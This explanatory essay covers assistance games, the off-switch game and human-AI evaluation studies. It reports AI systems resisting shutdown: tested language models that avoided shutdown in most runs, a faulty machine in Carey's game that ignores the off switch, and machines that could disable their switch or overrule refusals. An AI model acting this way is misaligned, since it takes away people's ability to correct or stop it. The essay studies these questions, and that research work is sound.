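In the office game the baseline is 1.5, so the benefit is about 67.77 for the best pair and 67.5 for the person who always makes her favourite. *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) makes the same comparison using costs instead of rewards. Its measure is negative when a kitchen robot drops so much flour and glass that the person would have baked the pie at less cost alone. It is infinite if the person burns every pie and the robot never does, since she would never finish alone.

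Russell claims in *If We Succeed* that a robot solving an assistance game has nonnegative value to people, under certain assumptions about its prior's bias and support (the set of objectives to which the prior gives some probability). He credits the result to the 2016 paper. It is not among the three theorems in that paper's main text, but the argument for it is short. The argument assumes that the machine can do nothing, and that an idle machine leaves the person exactly where she would have been without one.

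1. Take the pair in which the person does what is best alone and the machine stays idle. Its value is *V*₀.
2. That pair is one of the pairs available, so the best pair has a value of at least *V*₀.
3. Subtracting *V*₀ shows that the best pair's average benefit is at least zero.

The argument does not cover how good the machine's information is. If the machine could learn nothing from the person's behaviour, the best pair might leave the machine idle, and the benefit would then be zero. Russell's stronger statement that the person is "better off" holds only if some way of using the machine is better than leaving it idle.

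The prior has to be right because *J* is an average weighted by it. The car that never learned which passenger it had drove gently and produced an average benefit of 1, but only because the two types were equally common. If nine out of ten passengers are really in a hurry, driving gently produces an average loss of 0.6.

The person does not have to play optimally. Suppose she carries on as she would alone, and the machine responds as well as possible to that behaviour. The machine can still stay idle, so on average she does no worse than she would without it. The result is therefore more useful than a theorem about perfect teammates, but it does require the machine to have an accurate model of how she behaves. In practice, the main ways it could fail are wrong priors and wrong models of people.

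### Benefit on average and benefit for every objective

A machine can benefit people on average and still make some of them worse off. Let *B*(θ) be the benefit to a person with objective θ. The argument above shows that the average of *B*(θ) over the prior is at least zero. This does not imply the stronger guarantee that *B*(θ) is at least zero for every θ, even when the prior is right, both players are optimal and the machine can stay idle without penalty.

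A variation on the office game shows why. Suppose each item the machine makes uses up wire worth 0.6, and the machine may also make nothing. Running the machine is now worthwhile only for a person with a clear preference. In the best pair, the machine makes 90 of an item when the person makes two of it, and makes nothing when she makes one of each. The average total is about 15.88 and the baseline is still 1.5, so the average benefit is about 14.4.

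Alone, a person whose θ is 0.58 would make two paperclips, worth 1.16. If the machine observes this choice, it makes 90 paperclips at a loss of 0.02 each, and her total falls to −0.64. Her best choice is then to make one of each, which stops the machine and leaves her with 1.00. She is worse off by 0.16 because the machine exists. Almost everyone whose θ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 is also worse off, although nobody loses more than 0.2.

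They lose because their actions now also instruct the machine. If a person makes two paperclips, the machine makes 90 more, and if she doesn't want those, she has to do her own work less well to prevent it. A signal that took no effort to send and always made the machine stand idle would solve the problem, because anyone could send it and then do exactly what she would have done alone. This is one reason off switches matter, provided that the machine obeys them.

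Some games offer the stronger guarantee without a special signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, studied a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player adds one. The first shape needs both new blocks at the side of the stack, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The person places her block first.

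Suppose the robot assumes that the person acts as she would alone. If she wants the first shape, she has to put her block at the side, but if she wants the second, she could begin in either place. If the robot's initial probability for the first shape is *b*, seeing a block at the side raises it to at most 2*b*/(1 + *b*). When *b* is 0.2, that limit is one third, so the robot still expects the second shape and puts its own block on top. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the second shape. A person who wants the first shape therefore can't get it whatever she does, even though she could have built it alone. The robot still does well on average, because four people in five want the second.

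A robot that expects people to choose informative actions can do better. A person who wants the second shape loses nothing by starting on top, so a block on top can signal the second shape, and a block at the side can signal the first. The robot then finishes the right shape for both people. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game action-separable if people can signal each objective with a different action without losing anything. They prove that in such games a single round of this reasoning lets perfectly rational players do as well, under every objective, as if the robot had known the objective from the start. If the robot could also have stayed idle, nobody is worse off than without it. The variation on the office game isn't action-separable because the person with θ at 0.58 loses something by signaling.

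### Larger games and less rational people

The reduction to a single decision-maker is useful in theory, but the coordinator has far too many rules to consider. If the person has three possible actions and six possible objectives, there are 3⁶, or 729, rules at every step, and each new objective triples the number.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid searching through them. A Bellman update calculates the value of a plan backwards from the last step, by adding the reward now to the discounted value of what comes next. While doing this, the algorithm has already fixed how the machine will respond to each of the person's possible actions. Since the person knows her own objective, the algorithm can simply work out her best action for each objective and ignore the rest. With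 θ included in the state *s*, the update is

value(*s*) = *R*(*s*) + γ max over *a*ᴴ of Σ *T*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ, *s*′) × value of the machine's next plan after *a*ᴴ, at *s*′,

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′. The search now covers only the machine's actions, and Malik and colleagues prove that it still finds the optimal policy.

The update was tested on a cooking game in which a person wants one of several recipes and the machine has to work out which. With two ingredients and three recipes, the old method took 394.5 seconds and the new one took 0.11, about 3,500 times faster. With four or more recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds.

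With the same change, the algorithm no longer has to assume that the person always picks her best action. It can replace the maximum over her actions with an average weighted by how likely she is to choose each one. A common model is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its value). If her two actions are worth 1 and 0, a person with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and a person with β = 5 picks it more than 99% of the time. The argument for non-negative benefit still holds for such a person if the baseline is what she would achieve alone, mistakes included, and the machine chooses its best plan using the correct model of those mistakes.

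Fisac and colleagues had already used Boltzmann rationality in a cooking game with four recipes. They compared a pair in which the person teaches and the robot learns with a pair in which the person ignores the robot's uncertainty and the robot interprets her actions accordingly. For a person with β = 5, the first pair made the right meal 97% of the time and the second 46%. For a very erratic person, with β = 1, the success rates fell to 29% and 24%, since a machine can learn little from actions that are nearly random.

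The people in these experiments were simulated, so the results depend on whether real people teach machines in the same way. In Malik and colleagues' game, when the simulated people acted as if they were alone, success fell from over 90% to about 70% for rational people and about 40% for less rational ones. Their pilot study with real people found some signs of teaching, but they describe it as very preliminary.

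These games were also very small. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work dealt with about ten possible objectives or fewer, whereas the building game in that paper has about 10⁴⁰⁰.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a prior. The person and the assistant play many short rounds, and the person's objective can change between rounds in any sequence fixed in advance. The assistant sees the person's action, responds, and then sees the reward, which the machine in the original game never sees. The paper compares their performance with that of the best fixed pair of policies chosen in hindsight.

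Over many rounds, their algorithms guarantee an average reward that approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that standard. Halving the shortfall from this 63% level takes about 16 times as many rounds, or 4 times as many if the players agree in advance on a code for the person's signals. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

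This is a strong result about learning, but it does not establish benefit. If the best pair would average 0.9 per round and the person alone would average 0.7, the guarantee is about 0.57, less than she would average alone. She would also have to follow the algorithm designed for her, which plans for both players. A proof of benefit would have to compare these algorithms with the person working alone as well as with the best possible pair.

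## When does deferring to a person benefit that person?

An off switch protects people only if the machine lets them use it, and a machine with a fixed objective may have reason to prevent that. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine that is trying to serve a person, but is unsure what she wants, would let her decide whether to switch it off.

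### The off-switch game

The machine has one action in mind and moves first. It can:

- act without asking, which is worth *U* to the person;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- propose the action and wait, after which the person either lets it go ahead, for *U*, or switches the machine off, for 0.

The person knows *U*, while the machine has only a probability for each possible value.

Suppose a travel assistant could move passengers to an earlier flight. For nine passengers in ten, getting home sooner is worth 10. The tenth has a meeting she can't leave, so the change would leave her 20 worse off. Without the assistant nobody would change flights, so the no-assistance baseline is 0. Rebooking without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average, but it harms one passenger in ten. If the assistant asks first, and passengers always answer correctly, nine accept, the tenth refuses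 and loses nothing, and the average rises to 9.

Theorem 1 in the paper generalises this to any action and any beliefs about its value:

1. A faultless person allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so waiting is worth *U* or 0, whichever is larger.
2. That is at least as much as acting (*U*) and at least as much as switching off (0), whatever *U* is.
3. The average value of waiting is therefore at least as high as that of either alternative. It is strictly higher if the machine gives some probability to *U* being positive and some to its being negative.

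We can also calculate the advantage of waiting. Let *G* be the average gain from the action, counting cases where it does harm as zero, and let *L* be the average loss, counting cases where it does good as zero. In the example, *G* is 9 and *L* is 2. Acting is worth *G* − *L*, waiting is worth *G*, and switching off is worth zero, so waiting beats acting by *L* and switching off by *G*. The machine's incentive to wait is the smaller of *G* and *L*.

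Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with a standard theorem on the value of information. An agent that maximises expected utility can't expect to lose by receiving free information before it chooses, because it can always ignore what it learns. If the travel assistant could look in the passenger's diary first, it would also average 9, so the diary and the question are each worth 2.

The person's answer has this value only because it depends on *U*. If something random pressed the switch, such as a lightning strike that cut the power, waiting would never beat the machine's own best choice.

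### People who make mistakes

Now suppose the passenger gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whichever flight suits her. Waiting is then worth 9(1 − *e*) − 2*e*, or 9 − 11*e*. Acting is worth 7, so waiting is better only when *e* is below 2/11, about 18%. In general, waiting is better than acting when *e* is less than *L*/(*G* + *L*).

| What the assistant does | Passenger who wants the earlier flight | Passenger with the meeting | Average |
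|---|---|---|---|
| Rebooks without asking | 10 | −20 | 7 |
| Asks a faultless passenger | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Asks one who errs 5% of the time | 9.5 | −1 | 8.45 |
| Asks one who errs 30% of the time | 7 | −6 | 5.7 |

With the same beliefs about flights, the assistant should therefore ask before rebooking if the passenger errs 5% of the time, but rebook without asking if the passenger errs 30% of the time.

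We can also use the table to test Russell's 2017 claim that people can sometimes expect more reward with the robot, whatever their objective. He credited this result to the off-switch work. The claim is nearly right if the passenger is faultless. Nobody is worse off than without the assistant, but the passenger with the meeting gains nothing, so "no less" would be more accurate than "more". This guarantee holds even if the prior is wrong, because waiting for a faultless person is safe for every value of *U*. But if the passenger ever approves a change that is bad for her, the guarantee no longer holds for every objective, and only the average benefit remains.

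Wrongly refusing good changes does more to make a machine stop deferring than wrongly approving bad ones. Let *f* be the rate at which people refuse a good change and *g* the rate at which they approve a bad one. Waiting is worth 9(1 − *f*) − 2*g*, which beats acting when 9*f* + 2*g* is less than 2. Wrong approvals harm people, but on their own they never make acting better than waiting, since a machine that acts makes every bad change anyway. A cautious passenger who never approves a bad change, but refuses a quarter of the good ones, would be safe with an assistant that asked. But an assistant that maximises her average benefit won't ask, and she loses 20 if she has a meeting.

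Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that deferring is different from learning. A machine that defers must do what the person says, while one that only learns can take the answer into account and still overrule it. Suppose 100 passengers are offered an earlier flight and err 30% of the time. Of the 90 who want it, 27 refuse by mistake, and 7 of the other 10 refuse correctly. Rebooking all 34 despite their refusals would gain 270 and lose 140, so a machine free to choose would do it. Asking the passengers first has no downside for such a machine, but it would ignore every refusal.

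In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob considers booking a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Here *G* is 40.5 and *L* is 0.5, so Rob stops deferring once Alice's error rate passes about 1.2%. The errors could come from a bad microphone, or from lying or self-deception, which are harder to fix.

Real people may be more careful when more is at stake. Theorem 2 in the off-switch paper covers this case for a machine whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve. The incentive to wait is one product minus another. The first is the variance of the machine's beliefs multiplied by how sharply the person's chance of approving rises as the action gets better. The second is the absolute value of the machine's average estimate of the action's worth, multiplied by the chance that the person will overrule the machine's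 best guess. The machine should wait when the first product is larger, so uncertainty and a discerning person favour waiting, while confidence and frequent overruling make it less worthwhile.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler a big red off switch, because the car can be fairly sure what it should do and the toddler would press the switch for reasons unrelated to the driving.

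The theorem's usefulness depends on how accurate its model of human error is. Under the Boltzmann model, the person with β = 1 who errs 27% of the time when 1 is at stake would err only about once in 22,000 when 10 is at stake. People who make large mistakes about important matters don't fit this model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both the bell curve and the Boltzmann model, and finds that the machine's choice still depends on only five statistics.

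### Too little uncertainty and too much

A machine that is certain what a person wants has no reason to defer to her if she makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for their off-switch game, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds the same when the person's choices are signals of what she wants. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for the machine to defer to such a person, but it isn't always sufficient.

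Machines made as uncertain as possible would be useless, even though uncertainty makes them more willing to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a designer who knows roughly what customers want and programs a machine that gets a noisy observation of each customer's preference. The designer can make the machine more willing to defer by having it treat that observation as less reliable than it is. Past a certain point, this made the machine safer to correct but less valuable to its customer. The human-machine system was most valuable when the machine was as uncertain as the evidence justified.

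The loss was larger when the machine had more actions to choose from. Suppose an assistant can propose one of ten hotels, and only one suits the customer. If it ignores what it has learned about her and picks at random, she can use the off switch to reject any unsuitable hotel, but nine times out of ten this leaves her without a room.

Whether a machine defers can also depend on how it represents uncertainty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that machines must represent uncertainty to defer, and recommends sets of probabilities when there is too little information for exact ones. Neth warns that agents with such imprecise beliefs sometimes prefer to avoid free information, as do some agents that give extra weight to the worst case. Even an ordinary expected-utility maximiser may refuse information if it isn't certain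 that it will update its beliefs correctly, and exact updating is often too hard to compute. The comparison with the value of information therefore holds for a narrower class of machines than the simple game suggests.

### Deference as the machine learns

If uncertainty is the reason to defer, the reason should weaken as the machine learns. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called this the problem of fully updated deference. The travel assistant shows how quickly it can happen:

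| Probability that the passenger wants the earlier flight | Acting | Waiting for a faultless passenger | Error rate above which the machine acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

In the last row asking is worth only 0.02, even with a faultless passenger, so the slightest cost of interrupting her would outweigh it.

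*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this process over repeated orders. A simulated robot with ten possible actions used a person's orders to infer what she wanted, then took the action its estimate favoured. It became less obedient over time, until it followed an order only when that order was the best one available. It also earned more reward for the person than a robot that always obeyed. The paper proves that the best possible robot always obeys if and only if the person is perfectly rational. The more mistakes she makes, the more she eventually gains from the robot's disobedience, although the robot also learns more slowly from her orders.

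On this account, a beneficial machine should defer less as it learns what a person wants. A passenger has little use for an assistant's questions if it already knows her plans. The off-switch paper adds that deferring to a person can still be useful when the machine knows her preferences, because she may know a fact about the world that it doesn't. A machine that understood her wishes perfectly could still choose a course that she can see will be disastrous.

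Another reply, from Thorstad (2026) in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is that a request to shut down is itself evidence. A machine may have good reason to continue before the request, but the request should raise its estimate of the chance that continuing will end badly. How much this helps depends on the stakes. If the travel assistant is 99.9% sure that the passenger wants the earlier flight, and she errs 1% of the time, a refusal lowers its confidence to about 91%. Rebooking is then still worth about 7.3 on average, so it would overrule her. But if the loss from a wrong decision were 2,000 instead of 20, the same refusal would stop it. A confident machine can therefore still defer on the decisions that matter most, provided it recognises how bad the bad outcome would be.

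Thorstad also describes tests that suggest clear requests matter for current language models, though these models don't work by solving assistance games. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had 13 models solve math problems and told them partway through that asking for another problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then removed the resistance in three leading models by explaining either how to let the shutdown happen or the reason for it.

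A machine with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from those sources and only then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) attributes this concern to the off-switch researchers themselves. The value of information gives a machine a reason to learn the person's view, but not a reason to leave her in control while it does so.

### Errors in the machine's model

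The case for letting deference fade assumes that the machine has learned correctly. Suppose the travel assistant is 99.9% confident when it should be 90% confident, and the passenger errs 1% of the time. Because it is overconfident, it rebooks without asking her, so she has no chance to catch its mistake. She averages 7, when asking would have given her 8.89.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single programming error can make a person lose on average, whatever orders she gives. In his game, a hidden quantity θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, so either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. In one case in ten, a sign error makes the machine calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. The machine then prefers the risky action whatever it learns about θ, and evidence that θ is 1 strengthens that preference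 when it should reverse it. The person therefore loses 50 in one game out of twenty. This is an average loss of 2.5 per game, and the other games can't make up for it because the highest possible reward is 2.

Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine expects a large reward from carrying on and so ignores the instruction to stop. Theorem 1 is valid, but it applies to a machine whose model of the person's reward is correct, and people most need an off switch when the machine is faulty.

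Milli and colleagues had already suggested a partial remedy. In their simulations, a robot whose model left out some features the person cared about was too disobedient, and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features made the robot more obedient and did less damage, so designers should err towards including too many. They also proposed a trial period in which the robot follows every order but checks whether it would have obeyed based on its model. If it would often have disobeyed a person's first order, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. With a ten-order trial, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when none were.

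The test works because one simple way of estimating preferences, which picks the objective that makes the orders most probable, almost always agrees with a person's first order. The test may not catch other faults, and Carey objects that a machine protected against only some kinds of error will resist correction when it has the others. Neth similarly points out that the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying the right objective, but if people can send misleading signals, designers must specify the right prior instead, which may be just as hard.

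### Private information

The original game assumes that the person knows what the action is worth, but a capable machine may know things about it that she doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied what happens when each side sees only part of the situation. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the machine has a program that works on only one of them. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program is worth:

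| | Legacy program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

The person knows the version (the row), and the machine knows whether the program is legacy or modern (the column). If the machine always asks, she should refuse on version 1.0, where the program is worth −1 on average, and accept on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The overall average is then 1. If the machine instead runs legacy programs without asking and asks only about modern ones, the average rises to 7/4, even though she answers as before. So the best plan sometimes has the machine act without asking her, even when she is perfectly rational and they have the same aims.

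The cause is poor communication. If the machine could tell her which program it had, she could approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the machine could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that a machine can always defer to a rational person who has all the information it has, or to whom it can report everything it has observed.

Partial improvements can have the opposite effect and make the machine ask less often. Consider a variation with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the machine always asks her under the best plan, and the average benefit is 1. If she sees the full number, the machine runs one kind of program without asking under the best plan, and the average rises to 4/3. But a person on version 1.1 can then no longer refuse that program and loses 2 whenever it runs, where before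 she would have lost nothing. In other examples, letting the machine send one more kind of message changes it from always asking to hardly ever asking.

A machine that knows everything the person knows has no need to ask her anything, but it can still respect her wish for it to stop. *Human Control* (2023) proves that, under some conditions, a machine in an assistance game will shut down when it is certain that a vigilant person would want it to. Among other conditions, the machine must know what she has observed, and she must never request an unnecessary shutdown. The second condition rules out mistaken requests to stop, the errors that most undermine deference.

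### Deference as a fixed rule

Designers could instead require the machine to ask every time, whatever it calculates. For the passenger who errs 30% of the time, this rule lowers the average from 7 to 5.7 but cuts the expected loss of a passenger with a meeting from 20 to 6. Someone who cares more about avoiding serious harm than about the average could reasonably choose this rule.

A rule of this kind also helped in Carey's game. When he hard-coded the machine to obey a shutdown order, the person could ask for the safe action and stop the machine if it did anything else, which gave her 0.9 on average. The machine's safety then depended on one small piece of code rather than on the whole prior and reward function. But if the faulty machine could bypass the switch, it did, and the person lost this protection.

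Carey tried to fix this by rewarding the machine for shutting down. With a large reward, it shut down even when it was working properly, so it produced nothing. When the reward equaled the expected value of continuing, a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch was enough to make the machine avoid it, while a tiny penalty was enough to prevent that. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes lexicographic utilities, which rank some aims above others no matter how much of the lower-ranked aim is at stake. These would stop a small benefit from outweighing a higher-ranked aim, but designers would still have to rank the aims correctly.

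Another approach is to train machines to have no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time, so that they gain nothing by resisting shutdown. Thorstad examines the example of a machine that collects coins on a grid. A game lasts two steps, but the machine can press a button to add three more, which gives it time to collect both coins. An ordinary machine learns to press the button. A machine with no preference about length is as likely to choose the short game as the long one, so it collects fewer coins on average. Putting more coins out of reach of the short game can make this loss arbitrarily large. Thorstad calls the loss a safety tax, and argues that it is worth accepting only if machines would otherwise resist shutdown when it matters.

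## What counts as success under this definition?

A machine that accepts being switched off may collect fewer coins and still leave its owner better off. Success under Russell's definition depends on the owner's result, but researchers usually test machines on their own. Trials that measure people's results have sometimes produced very different findings from those tests.

### Two ways of scoring a machine

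A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. The machine usually works alone, and its score is the share of tasks it gets right. Under Russell's definition, the score would instead be how much better the person does with the machine's help than without it.

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to book a table at "the Italian place near the office", and there are two such places. A table at the right one is worth 10 to her, and a table at the wrong one is worth −10 because her guests will be waiting somewhere else. Answering a question subtracts 1. Without the assistant she would phone the restaurant herself, which subtracts 2, so the baseline is 8. A benchmark gives one point for each correct booking the assistant makes without help.

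| What the assistant does | Benchmark score | Worth to her | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses, and is right 60% of the time | 60% | 2 | −6 |
| Guesses, and is right 80% of the time | 80% | 6 | −2 |
| Asks which restaurant she means | 0% | 9 | +1 |
| Does nothing, so she phones | 0% | 8 | 0 |

The two assistants that guess have the best benchmark scores, but she would be better off without either. Raising guessing accuracy from 60% to 80% makes the assistant more capable but still not beneficial. At 90%, she is as well off with the assistant as without it, and guessing becomes better than asking only above 95%.

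Doing nothing also scores better than a bad guess. Russell expects a machine that is unsure of a person's preferences to be "minimally invasive", meaning it generally avoids changing things when it doesn't know how much the person values them. He adds that even a machine that knows nothing about her preferences will take actions that give her more options. For example, the assistant might hold a table at both restaurants until she chooses.

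Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that current benchmarks mostly reward confident, definite answers and rarely test whether a system can ask a good question. They also cite work by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, who found that making an AI as accurate as possible on its own can make it less useful to the person working with it, because people find it hard to predict when a complex model will be wrong. For example, an adviser who is right 90% of the time and whose mistakes all involve the same kind of case may be more useful than one who is right 95% of the time but errs at random, because the client can learn to handle that kind of case herself.

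### Choosing the baseline

If two systems are tested on the same people, subtracting the baseline can't change which has the higher average, because the same number is subtracted from both. But developers often test their systems on different people, who had different help before using them. The invented figures below are for two clinics where nurses decide which service each patient needs.

| Correct decisions per 100 patients | System A, city clinic | System B, village clinic |
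|---|---|---|
| Nurses with no tool | 40 | 40 |
| Nurses with their existing tool | 75 | 45 |
| Nurses with the new system | 80 | 65 |
| Best possible use of the new system | 98 | 70 |
| Gain over no tool | +40 | +25 |
| Gain over the existing tool | +5 | +20 |
| Shortfall from the best possible use | 18 | 5 |

System A has the larger gain over no tool, and System B has the larger gain over the tool the nurses were already using. For a clinic deciding what to buy, the existing tool is the right baseline because the nurses would otherwise keep using it. The taxi was the baseline in the self-driving car example for the same reason. Comparing with no tool addresses the broader historical question of whether the nurses are better off for having had any such software.

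Using the best possible pair as the standard shows how much a clinic could still gain through training or a better screen layout, and System A has more room for improvement. But a small shortfall from that standard isn't evidence of benefit, because a useless system that everybody uses perfectly has no shortfall. Each machine also has its own best possible pair, so this standard can reverse a ranking even when the same nurses try both systems.

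### Training an assistant on the joint result

*AssistanceZero*, a 2025 paper that Russell co-wrote, describes an assistant that researchers trained on the joint result and then tested with people. In a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about building with cubes, a person and the assistant build a house together in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. The person sees the finished house as a transparent outline, but the assistant sees only the blocks already in place and what the person does. Either can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Correctly placing or breaking a block adds one point to their shared score, and doing so incorrectly subtracts one.

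The researchers first tried PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error, with a simulated person who imitated how people build. Working alone, the simulated person completed 70.8% of a house with 200 block actions. With the PPO assistant, the figures were 71.6% and 203, so the assistant made almost no difference. Most of its blocks had been wrong early in training, and it had learned to build little or nothing. Another version of PPO did act, but the pair then completed only 62.4% of the house, less than with the idle assistant.

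The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. The assistant helped slightly more, but they warn in a footnote that this approach no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous. Such an assistant might gain by stopping the person from building, so that it could place the blocks itself.

Their own algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, separates working out what the person wants from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level by simulating how a game might continue. AlphaZero can do this because it has the rules of the game and knows which positions win. The assistant knows neither what the person will do next nor which house she wants, so a neural network estimates four things from the history so far:

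- which block belongs at each position in the finished house;
- what the person will do next;
- which of the assistant's own actions look promising;
- how much reward is still to come.

The program uses these estimates to simulate what might follow from each action. If the network gives a 70% probability that a position should hold stone, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the probability is 40%, the expected reward is −0.2, and the assistant does better to leave the position alone until the person's behaviour provides more evidence. After each batch of games, training adjusts the network to fit the actual house, the person's actions, the rewards that followed and the choices the simulations favoured. With the same simulated person as before, the pair completed 79.8% of the house, and the person needed only 158 actions.

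The researchers compared eight simulated people with recordings of five volunteers to find a more realistic one. Those that only maximised reward built much faster than the volunteers, and those that only copied recorded actions built more slowly. One that combined copying with planning completed 75% of a house in ten minutes, close to the volunteers' 80%, and the researchers used it to train the final assistant.

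They compared it with two assistants modelled on commercial products. One predicts the person's next action and takes it when confident, much as GitHub Copilot completes a line of code. The other starts from the first and learns to imitate an expert human helper from nine recorded sessions, which resembles an early stage of chatbot training. The results with the simulated person were:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's block actions | Share built by the assistant |
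|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then took part in a user study. Each built the same house five times, once for practice and then once in each of four conditions: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human player. The order of the conditions varied, and nobody told participants which helper they had. They needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On average they rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break several others that were wrong in the same way.

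This is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant in a setting far larger than the earlier ones, though sixteen people is a small sample. The study also leaves out the usual final stage of chatbot training, in which people rate responses and the chatbot learns to produce highly rated ones. The researchers judged that method a poor fit for the game because more than half of an assistant's actions are movements, which are hard to rate one at a time. Every participant also had a blueprint, so there was no doubt about what they wanted. Saving block actions was a benefit because the task was to finish the house, but someone who plays Minecraft for the pleasure of building might prefer to place the blocks herself.

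### Medical advice

People without a blueprint have to explain their situation to the machine, and a trial of medical advice suggests how much can go wrong when they do. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to say what might be wrong and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

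The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
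| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. About 43% of all answers gave the right course of action, and the groups did not differ significantly. Compared with people's ordinary methods, then, using a model gave roughly no benefit in deciding what to do and made people worse at working out what was wrong.

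Command R+ was the weakest of the three models at naming conditions on its own but named them most often in conversation, though the margins of error for the conversations overlap.

Information was lost in both directions. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 the participant's first message left out something the model needed. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. In participants' final answers, 38.7% of the conditions were right, so people were not very good at picking out the correct suggestions. The models were also inconsistent. When two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

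Professionals have had some of the same trouble. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a language model improved doctors' diagnoses only marginally. In both studies the AI alone did better than the doctors using it. Kulveit and colleagues cite an exception, a study in which people and AI appraised medical evidence together. The pairs assessed systematic reviews with 89% to 96% accuracy and did better than either alone.

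The models' score when working alone leaves out a difficult part of the task. They were given a full description of the case, written by doctors, while a real patient has to notice the symptoms and guess which ones matter. The score therefore doesn't justify taking patients out of the process. The trial also differed from real life, since the participants were playing a role and were not ill or frightened.

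### Programming

METR (2025), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Programmers might be expected to gain more from AI because they are expert users who can usually tell whether their code works, and these developers had expected it to make them faster. METR was more confident that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up than that AI slows developers down.

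The trial covered February to June 2025, and the tools have improved a lot since then. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect.

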